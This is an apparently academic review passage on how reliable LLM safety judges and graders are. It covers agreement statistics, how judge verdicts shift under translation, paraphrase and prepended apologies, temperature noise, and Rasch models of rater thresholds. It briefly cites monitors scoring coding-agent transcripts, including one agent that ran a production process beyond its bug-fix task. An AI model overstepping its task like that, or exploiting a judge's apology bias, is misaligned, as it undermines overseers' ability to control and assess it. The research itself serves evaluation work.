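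The largest comparison with human labels concerns general answer quality, not safety. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, exact-match agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third.

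Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. If the judge and the experts had used two verdicts equally often, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and with three equally common verdicts it would give 0.77. Exact match excluded every comparison that the experts had called a tie, but kappa apparently included them, so much of the gap on MT-Bench probably comes from how judges handled ties. The recommendation to report kappa next to raw agreement still makes sense if both cover the same items.

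### Same meaning, different words

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether rewording a response changes a judge's safety verdict. They machine-translated each English response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each regulated-advice response in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or with the verdict at the end. The table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question across these versions, as alpha with raw agreement in brackets.

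| Judge | Regulated advice, translated | Regulated advice, paraphrased | Violence and crime, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.34 (78%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined (100%) | 0.13 (99%) | 0.50 (85%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.65 (85%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.08 (98%) | 0.37 (95%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.49 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
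| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.63 (98%) | 0.75 (95%) |

Haiku has a much higher alpha than Command A, even though it gave translated advice the same verdict only 80% of the time, compared with 99% for Command A. Command A rated nearly everything safe, and when it did flag a response, it seldom flagged the translation too. Haiku flagged many responses and usually flagged them again in another language. A safety grader's flags matter most, and Haiku's were more dependable, though someone who wants few changes of verdict would prefer Command A.

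In one example, a user asked for the credit score of a woman in Nairobi, and the model replied with a range of 700 to 750. Gemini rated the English version safe. It rated the Hindi translation unsafe because the reply gave a definite answer in a regulated field without explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the unsafe rating. The researchers found that, in the pairs they read, Gemini was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting what a response had left out.

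These tests probably overstate the inconsistency somewhat. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts would have changed on a second run with identical text. Nobody checked all the translations and paraphrases by hand. One of the ten rewrites cut the response to one or two sentences, which could remove a warning and justify a different verdict.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with a copy of itself that opened with an apology and a refusal but then continued unchanged. The content was equally safe, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer, favoring it over the original by 97 percentage points across all comparisons, and GPT-4o favored it by 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, while Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

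The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons but did not disappear. When the researchers added the apology to every response from one of two competing models, that model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rate shifted by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. The judges all date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

The judges' agreement with human raters did not reveal this weakness. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, at 62%, and was the least affected by apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 71%, yet favoured the apologetic copy by 66%. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies, but it will fail when a harmful response contains one.

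Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a study of general tasks, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI judges a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. That test covered only ten questions. Dev and colleagues also found judges sensitive to small formatting changes, and none of the judge configurations they tried was reliable on every test.

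### Asking the same judge again

A grader can disagree with itself when it scores the same input repeatedly. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items switched between pass and fail, with up to about half of the runs disagreeing. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba forced the model to choose the most likely word every time. Some newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting, so this partial remedy is unavailable for them.

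Seven borderline items can't show how often verdicts change in general. In *The Safety Operator*, the judge rarely changed its verdict at temperature 0, which suggests that such changes are uncommon across a whole test set. Both findings can hold if verdicts change mostly in close cases. Yagubyan found that pattern by asking each judge to compare the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, but the rate was only 4% to 6% for the median question and zero for about a third of questions. Yagubyan used answers of nearly equal quality and varied their order, so the rates would probably be lower for easier comparisons.

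Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how a model can give different answers at temperature 0. A provider processes many users' requests in batches, and the software may use a different calculation routine depending on the batch. This produces tiny numerical differences, which change the verdict only if the model rated the two options almost equally. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs, the most of any judge, but the models' overall win rates moved by only 0.5 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. This noise matters much more for a decision about a single output than for a model's overall violation rate.

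Errors that a judge makes consistently don't cancel out over repeated runs. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges repeatedly at temperature 0 and found an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 out of 1 on MT-Bench. Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly repeatable (0.988) but biased, favouring one answer position about 62% of the time. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no bias, so results for one version of a model don't necessarily apply to another.

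### Unfamiliar material

Judges tend to agree less with people in languages that are rare in their training data. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. Agreement exceeded 85% in most languages, including English, Arabic, French and Turkish, but was lower and more variable in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of judging in general, cites one study with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 across languages and another in which agreement was markedly lower for Bengali and Odia.

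The decline isn't uniform. The study that used Claude as its judge reports a kappa with its human annotator of 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two. It concludes that agreement does not degrade outside English, but 55 to 75 responses per group are too few to confirm or rule out a modest decline. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's labels for responses in South Asian languages agreed with human annotators' labels at an average kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised it to 0.67. *IndicSafe* takes this as a sign that many disagreements were borderline, but most of the disagreement remained.

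Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared judges with one another and found a similar pattern for violent topics. Alpha on the safety question was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, though raw agreement stayed near 90%. For regulated advice, alpha was close to zero in every language, including English, so there was little agreement for translation to reduce.

Changing the task can matter as much as changing the language. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict 8% of the time on MT-Bench and 25% of the time on JudgeBench. The strongest judges in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on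 MT-Bench, even though JudgeBench is harder.

Developers usually test safety judges on fixed collections of outputs, where the judges match human labels well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead tested four published judges on outputs from deliberate attempts to elicit harmful content, using 6,642 human-verified labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' overall accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. For the same kind of request, one judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy varied by topic too, and keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average to 70%.

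These figures don't describe ordinary traffic because, to reduce labelling, the researchers kept only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That judge had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, and the sample excluded the plain refusals that any judge would pass. The human labels also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with the labels on such responses even if it read them correctly.

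The selection does resemble a common setup where a second grader reviews the outputs that the first has flagged. The second grader never receives the easy cases that made its accuracy look high in testing, so a developer who plans to use it this way needs to test it on flagged outputs.

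## What do item response models add?

Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, estimate how much the output, the rubric question and the rater's flagging threshold each contribute to a rating, whereas an agreement coefficient gives a single number. They can therefore distinguish a grader that reads outputs well but flags too readily from one that gives erratic verdicts. This distinction is useful because a developer can often correct excessive flagging but not erratic verdicts.

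The direction of the disagreements already shows some of this information. In the earlier example of two pairs of graders with similar kappas, each grader in the first pair flagged 100 of the 200 items they disagreed on, while in the second pair one grader flagged all 200. A difference in threshold could explain every disagreement in the second pair, but neither grader in the first pair was stricter overall.

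### Building the model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a pupil's chance of answering a test question correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. For a yes-or-no safety verdict, the harmfulness of the output takes the place of ability, and the rater's flagging threshold takes the place of difficulty. If *p* is the probability of a flag, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = harmfulness − flagging threshold

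The left side is the log-odds of a flag, measured in logits. When harmfulness equals the threshold, the chance of a flag is 50%. Each additional logit of harmfulness multiplies the odds of a flag by about 2.7. The table compares two raters, with thresholds of −1 and +1.

| Harmfulness of the output | Threshold −1 flags | Threshold +1 flags | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 2% | 13% |
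| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% |

The last column assumes that only the output's harmfulness links the two verdicts, which may not hold for graders with similar training data.

The raters' thresholds are two logits apart in every row, yet they disagree on 61% of middling outputs and 13% of clearly harmful or harmless ones. An agreement coefficient for this pair would therefore depend on which outputs the researcher sampled, while the gap between their thresholds would stay the same if the model describes the raters correctly.

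A researcher can estimate the gap without knowing how harmful any output is. In each row, a flag from only the first rater is 7.4 times as likely as a flag from only the second, and the logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is the gap. So the researcher can count the disagreements in each direction and take the logarithm of their ratio. In practice, software estimates all the values together by finding those that make the observed ratings most probable.

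Rasch researchers call the threshold "severity", a term from exam marking, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks. On a scale that runs from harmless to harmful, a "severe" rater rarely gives high harm ratings and so flags less often.

Rubrics often contain several questions, and some are harder to answer "yes" to than others. For example, far fewer comments call for mass killing than contain an insult. The model therefore subtracts the question's difficulty as well as the rater's threshold. If an output is at 3, the question's difficulty is 2 and the rater's threshold is +1, the total is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which gives a 50% chance of a "yes".

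Ratings with more than two categories need one more term. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre set out in 1989, compares each category with the one just below it:

log(*P*<sub>*k*</sub> / *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = harmfulness of the output − difficulty of the question − rater's flagging threshold − step to category *k*

Here *P*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability that the rater chooses category *k*. Suppose the categories are "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe", the steps are −1 and +1, and the other terms add up to zero. The odds of "borderline" against "safe" are then 2.7 to 1, and the odds of "unsafe" against "borderline" are 1 to 2.7. The three probabilities are 21%, 58% and 21%.

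The harmfulness scale in an item response model has no natural zero. Adding 1 to the harmfulness of every output and 1 to every rater's threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the zero themselves, for example by setting the average threshold to 0 or by tying the scale to human ratings. If all the graders on a panel flag too little, a model fitted only to their ratings can't detect this, because the ratings would look the same as those from a panel with appropriate thresholds that had received milder outputs.

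### Checking whether the model holds

The same problem arises within a study if groups of raters have no outputs in common. Suppose graders A and B read one batch, C and D read another, and C and D flag twice as often. C and D may have lower thresholds for flagging, or their batch may be more harmful, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five ratings per output and stresses that raters' assignments must also overlap. Overlap is difficult to arrange with people, but automated graders can all read every output.

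Researchers then check how well each rater fits the model. For each verdict, they subtract the expected rating from the actual one, square the difference and divide by the variance that the model predicts. If the rater with a threshold of −1 passes the output at 3, which had a 98% chance of a flag, the result is about 55. When the chance of a flag is 50%, either verdict gives 1. The average over all of a rater's verdicts is called outfit. Infit is a weighted average that gives more weight to outputs near the rater's threshold, so that one very unexpected verdict can't dominate.

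Both statistics should be near 1, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional limits of 0.5 and 1.5. High values indicate erratic ratings, while low values indicate ratings that vary less than the model predicts, which can happen when a grader forms one overall impression and answers every question to match.

A poor fit doesn't prove that a rater is wrong, because the expected ratings come from the whole panel. In the earlier study of regulated advice, Claude Haiku disagreed with five other judges, although a literal reading of the rubric supported Haiku's ratings. Haiku would have stood out in a Rasch model of that panel, through either its threshold or its fit.

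Another check is whether the category steps are in the right order. "Unsafe" should require more harm than "borderline", so the second step should be higher than the first. If the steps in the example were +1 and −1, the probabilities would be 42%, 16% and 42%, and "borderline" would never be the most likely category at any level of harm. Categories with steps in the wrong order are called disordered, and they suggest that raters aren't using the middle of the scale for intermediate levels of harm. The usual remedy is to merge categories.

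A rater's threshold may vary by topic or prompt. For example, a grader might flag text about one religion more readily than text about another. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning and test for it by adding a term to the model for each combination of rater and topic, or of rater and prompt. If these terms clearly differ from zero, no single threshold describes the rater.

All these estimates need enough data. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examines when item response models risk distorting claims about AI systems. The problem cases include small or non-normally distributed sets of AI models. The studies below use nine or twelve graders, which is a small set for generalising to untested graders.

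### Nine language models on a human scale

The most detailed application of item response models to harmful content is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). It uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions. These range from whether the comment is negative, disrespectful or insulting to whether it dehumanises a group or calls for violence or genocide. The last question asks directly whether the comment is hate speech. The collection's creators had built it with a Rasch model, so a scale based on human ratings already existed.

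Nine language models answered the same questions. To compare the models' thresholds with people's, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values from the human data, and estimated only the models' thresholds and the category steps.

| Model | Flagging threshold (logits) |
|---|---|
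| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 |

All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. The models also differed from one another. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. The correlation was 0.52, so capability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in thresholds.

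The average threshold hides differences between questions. Relative to their overall thresholds, all nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally more reluctant to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment profanely told an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the extreme questions literally but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a group, perhaps because of safety training.

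Little of this is visible in agreement statistics. On the hate speech question, where the models all departed from the human scale in the same direction, they agreed with one another more than people did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people).

The order of the questions also shifted the thresholds. When the prompt began with genocide and ended with general sentiment, most models flagged less. The change was statistically significant for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four models with the lowest capability scores. GPT-OSS had the largest shift, about 0.6 logits, as large as the original gap between it and GPT-5.4. Asking one question at a time made less difference to most models, but it lowered MiniMax's threshold from −0.40 to −1.03. A developer's correction for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

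Sachdeva and Boudol used a larger set of 5,990 comments about 14 groups to test whether a comment's target affected the models' thresholds. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant shift. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jewish people. Thresholds for comments about gay people were generally higher. More capable models tended to have higher thresholds for comments about Black people, and less capable models tended to have lower ones. These shifts are relative to human ratings, which may also be uneven across groups, so they don't show whether the models or the people applied the definition consistently.

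The question about violence is the clearest example of what an agreement coefficient can miss. Its five answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that the comment calls for violence. The models' alpha was 0.758, higher than the 0.697 for people, and their average weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.87. Yet the category steps were disordered, as they were for dehumanisation and genocide. This could happen if raters agreed on comments that plainly do or don't call for violence but used the middle answers haphazardly. A developer who averaged the five-point ratings would then treat noise as differences in how strongly comments call for violence.

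Human raters have this problem too. The collection's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two categories because people's steps were out of order, and they merged the violence answers in the same way. With merged categories, a scale built only from the models' ratings ranked the 5,990 comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.92).

The models in this study labelled comments written by people, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds apply when they grade the outputs of other models. Each model rated each comment only once, at a temperature of 1 where the provider allowed it, and the comments were mostly in English.

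### When thresholds change a result

Good raters can have low agreement because their thresholds differ. Suppose one grader scores three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 4, 5 and 6. Both rank the outputs identically, but Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is −0.29, worse than chance. Subtracting 3 from the second grader's scores raises alpha to 1.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, built a more general version of this correction at the UK AI Security Institute. They use Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. The regression predicts a score from the grader, the language model that wrote the answer and the question. Researchers can add terms to test whether a grader favours its own model family or longer answers. They can also treat human and automated graders as two groups, so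 that estimates for graders with few ratings draw on data from the rest of their group.

In one example from Dubois and colleagues, people consistently gave higher scores than automated graders, and alpha was below zero. When the researchers removed each grader's average effect, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from the constant difference between graders. The researchers simulated all their data, so the example shows that the method can find such a difference, but not how common such differences are among real graders.

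Thresholds can also distort comparisons between systems, especially when different raters score different systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen people had rated summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on four seven-point scales. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. One rater, R10, gave unusually low scores and stayed near the middle of the scale, a habit known as centrality. The researchers measured centrality by giving each rater a separate set of category steps.

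In the raw averages, the model T5 scored highest among the machine-written summaries, followed by another model trained on examples of news summaries. After adjustment for the raters, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both models and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters, including R10, had scored one of these two models.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be read with caution. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because a joint model that included the source didn't work. Each fit sets its own zero, so a comparison between sources depends on how closely those zeros match. The choice between raw and adjusted scores can change a ranking, but the study doesn't establish which ranking is right.

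If every grader scores every output, adjustment matters much less for rankings, because a strict grader lowers all the systems' scores alike. The main question is how far the scores are from the right level. Sunkavalli (2026) studied this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, and fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study also covered 1,400 English essays, and its model calls cost about $460 in total.

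The models' correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. A correlation can't detect such gaps because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained people differed by about 1%. This exaggerates the contrast because it compares the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a like-for-like measure of spread.

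Sunkavalli also expected that removing these differences would change which models agreed best with people, but found no detectable change. The largest reversal between two models was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects, but it doesn't support the idea that uncorrected thresholds lead developers to pick the wrong grader.

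The Rasch model fit these essay scores poorly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, which suggests that each model's scores on the five parts of the rubric were too similar to count as separate judgments. Sunkavalli therefore checked the results against plain averages, which ranked the models in the same order. When all graders have scored all outputs, simple averages show most differences in threshold, and the Rasch model is most useful when ratings are missing.

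### Which disagreement can be corrected?

A developer can correct a difference in threshold if it stays the same across outputs, topics and prompts. If a classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, the developer can move the cut-off. For example, if the classifier's threshold is two logits too high and its scores behave like the probabilities in the Rasch model, the cut-off should drop from 0.5 to about 0.12. A prompted judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no cut-off to move, so the developer has to change its instructions and measure the threshold again. Both corrections need a standard to correct towards, such as the median human rater, although people also disagree about safety.

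Sunkavalli's audit used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each model's average difference from people, then subtracted that difference from the model's scores on other essays. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167, and a more flexible linear correction reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

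The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%, but wrongful passes increased. A developer who lowered a safety grader's threshold to reduce misses would similarly get more false flags.

The correction also becomes outdated when the model is updated. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score on the same essays fell by 133 points, and all five model updates in the study caused a detectable shift. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

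In other cases the difference isn't constant, so no single adjustment can remove it. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 transcripts of AI coding agents for harm, from 1 to 10. Two of the transcripts show this problem. The reference scores are approximate because they came from a more elaborate process that also relied on language models.

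| What the agent did | Reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a full production process when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Saved a website token that is public by design | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Adding one point to Gemini's scores brings both within a point of the reference. Adding six to Sonnet's would correct the first score but raise the second to 8. Lowering GPT-5.5's scores enough to correct the second would make the first far too low. Neither Sonnet nor GPT-5.5 distinguished the two cases, so rescaling their scores can't separate them. Apollo chose these transcripts to illustrate disagreement, so they don't show how often it happens.

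A grader may also respond too weakly to harm. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a graded-response model, which allows for this by giving each rater a slope as well as thresholds:

*P*(rating of at least *k*) = σ(slope × (quality − threshold for *k*))

With a threshold of 0, a grader with a slope of 1 has a 95% probability of flagging an output at 3 and a 5% probability of flagging one at −3. For a grader with the same threshold and a slope of 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 18%. Moving the second grader's threshold would bring one of its probabilities closer to the first grader's and push the other further away. The ordinary Rasch model gives every rater the same slope, so a difference in slope appears only as poor fit.

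Choi and colleagues first tested whether seven models gave stable ratings when the prompt contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. None met the study's consistency standards on every criterion. The researchers then compared the models with people. For the coherence of news summaries, the quality they inferred from each model's ratings rose steadily with the human score, though the rate differed between models. For some ratings of edited images, the inferred quality levelled off or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the models were judging something different from what people judged.

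In slides on the study, Choi and colleagues recommend rescaling the ratings in the first case but say it won't help in the second. Even for text, correlations with human scores were only about 0.2 to 0.5, so rescaling would leave considerable disagreement.

Cong and colleagues measured the variation in ratings that remains after a Rasch model accounts for raters' thresholds. Eight people and 17 small open-weight language models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models'. For each summary and criterion, they then averaged the distance between the actual and expected ratings. A large average means that, after adjusting for each rater's usual strictness, raters still disagree about the case or the Rasch model describes it badly.

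People and language models had trouble with different cases. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for estimates of the summaries' quality, but only 0.09 for the leftover distances. When the comparison included only the three expert raters and the larger language models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for leftover distances stayed at 0.09. Noise probably explains some of this weak correlation, since each distance is an average over only a few raters. Still, the two groups differed clearly by criterion. The language models had more trouble than people judging whether the source article supported a summary's claims, and less trouble judging whether the summary was coherent.

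Cong and colleagues suggest sending human raters the cases that are easy for humans but hard for language models. Simple features, such as a summary's length and the number of digits in it, helped only modestly to predict those cases. Given one such case and one other, the predictor picked out the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could correct a safety grader's threshold once with a small labelled sample, but would still need people to check individual outputs, and the grader's scores alone may not show which outputs to check.

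## When people disagree about safety, what should a grader be held to?

Developers usually judge a safety grader against human labels, but people who read the same conversation often disagree about whether it is safe. An evaluator can treat this disagreement as error and average it away, or treat it as a real difference of view that a single label would hide. These approaches lead to different tolerances, but under either one, requiring a grader to agree with people as often as they agree with one another can be a very weak standard.

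### 104 people, 350 conversations

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States, who all read the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. One "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so two raters who differed on a single question could reach opposite verdicts.

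The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 overall verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Google's own trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. By the experts' standard, a grader that always matched the crowd's majority vote would be wrong about a third of the time, mostly because it passed conversations the experts had flagged.

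### Do demographic groups flag differently?

Asian raters flagged 39.1% of the conversations, White raters 28.7%, and Black, Latine and multiracial raters together 33.9%. A Rasch analysis from October 2025 tested whether such gaps could be due to chance and reported significant racial disparities. The model predicts the log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict from the rater's race and gender and the conversation's topic, and allows for differences among individual raters and among conversations.

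The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The model estimates that White raters' odds of flagging were about a third of Asian raters' odds (a difference of 1.05 logits, *p* = 0.025). But the comparison involves only 25 White and 21 Asian raters, and the standard error of 0.47 is compatible with odds from about a seventh to nearly nine tenths as high. The gap between Asian raters and the combined group was not quite significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.059). The researchers combined the three groups after exploring the data, which makes the *p*-values harder to interpret.

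The effect of race also seemed to vary by topic. Three combinations of race and topic stood out, with *p*-values of 0.013, 0.062 and 0.076. The model contains 12 such combinations, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.004, which none of the three meets. Some topics were also rare, with only about four conversations (1%) on violence and about ten (3%) on legal matters.

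The topic results are also easy to misread. When a model includes combinations of race and topic, the main figure for race normally describes only the baseline topic, here gender and sexuality. The 1.05 logits would therefore apply to those conversations, not to all 350. The researchers conclude that the combined group was stricter on political conversations, but the coefficients imply that Asian raters still flagged more than the combined group did, with the gap shrinking from 0.73 logits to 0.26.

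The published fit statistics suggest that the model did not use all 36,400 verdicts. Two of them, AIC and BIC, penalise a model for each parameter, AIC by 2 and BIC by the natural logarithm of the number of observations. The published equation has 30 parameters and the two statistics differ by 216.3, so the logarithm is 216.3 / 30 + 2 = 9.21, which corresponds to about 10,000 verdicts. If the model also included the age effects that the researchers mention, the number would be about 6,400. Using every verdict might not make the comparison between racial groups much more precise, because the main limit is the number of raters.

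The researchers also simulated teams of three to ten raters. Reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten, and only two of the 12 team designs reached 70%. They treat 70% as both the level a team should reach and a practical upper limit. But they don't explain why 70% would be enough for a safety decision, and reliability was still rising at ten raters.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The researchers calculated agreement between pairs of raters, but the average of that doesn't depend on team size. The reliability of a team's average verdict does depend on size, but under the standard formula for averaging it would rise from 62% with three raters to about 85% with ten. If the figures are raw agreement, chance would produce about 55%, since raters flag about a third of the conversations. The simulation is therefore a poor basis for choosing a team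 size or a tolerance.

### Individuals and their scales

Individual raters can differ more than the group averages do. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues randomly selected five DICES raters and 100 conversations, then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. Agreement was poor by the traditional statistics. Pairs of raters gave identical ratings 28% to 63% of the time. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.24 across six safety ratings, ranging from 0.03 for policy violations to 0.62 for political affiliation.

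The Rasch model helped to explain why. The raters' flagging thresholds ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. For the same conversation, the strictest rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings were therefore about twelve times the most lenient rater's. Each rater nonetheless applied their own threshold consistently, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked as a yes-or-no choice.

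Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters held legitimately different views of harm. The raters' consistency rules out random clicking as the main cause of the disagreement, but someone who misread the instructions would be consistent too. The Rasch model is also flawed because it assumes that the six ratings are separate pieces of evidence, when one of them, the overall verdict, follows automatically from the other answers. Parts of the paper describe a nine-point scale and a study of scientists, apparently left over from an earlier version, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

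Raters can also differ in how they use a scale, in ways that a single threshold doesn't capture. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues at Google, 2025) studies this in two other datasets, one of AI-generated images and one of online comments. Crowd raters scored each item for harm from 0 to 4. For the images, trained raters also gave a yes-or-no verdict based on written guidelines.

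The researchers measured ordering and discrimination separately. Ordering is whether each higher score from a group means the item is more likely to be unsafe according to the reference. Discrimination is whether the group gives higher scores to unsafe items than to safe ones. On sexual images, White and Latine raters scored about equally on discrimination (0.64 and 0.62 out of 1), but Latine raters scored lower on ordering (0.34 against 0.45). A step from 2 to 3 by Latine raters was therefore weaker evidence that an image was unsafe under the guidelines, and averaging the two groups' scores would hide this difference.

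The group that seemed least aligned depended on the reference. Latine and East Asian groups were worst at ordering when measured against the trained raters, while Black groups were worst at both ordering and discrimination when measured against the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives, while the guidelines may have covered them. The study can't confirm that explanation, but it shows that a low score can reflect the choice of reference as much as the quality of the raters.

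Raters in the same demographic group were far from unanimous. In the image data, agreement within broad ethnic, age and gender groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and agreement with people outside the group ranged from 0.23 to 0.25. Black raters had one of the larger differences, with 0.26 within the group and 0.23 with others. Most of the disagreement would remain if a developer recruited from only one group, so balancing a panel by demographics doesn't guarantee that it represents the range of opinion.

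### Error or viewpoint?

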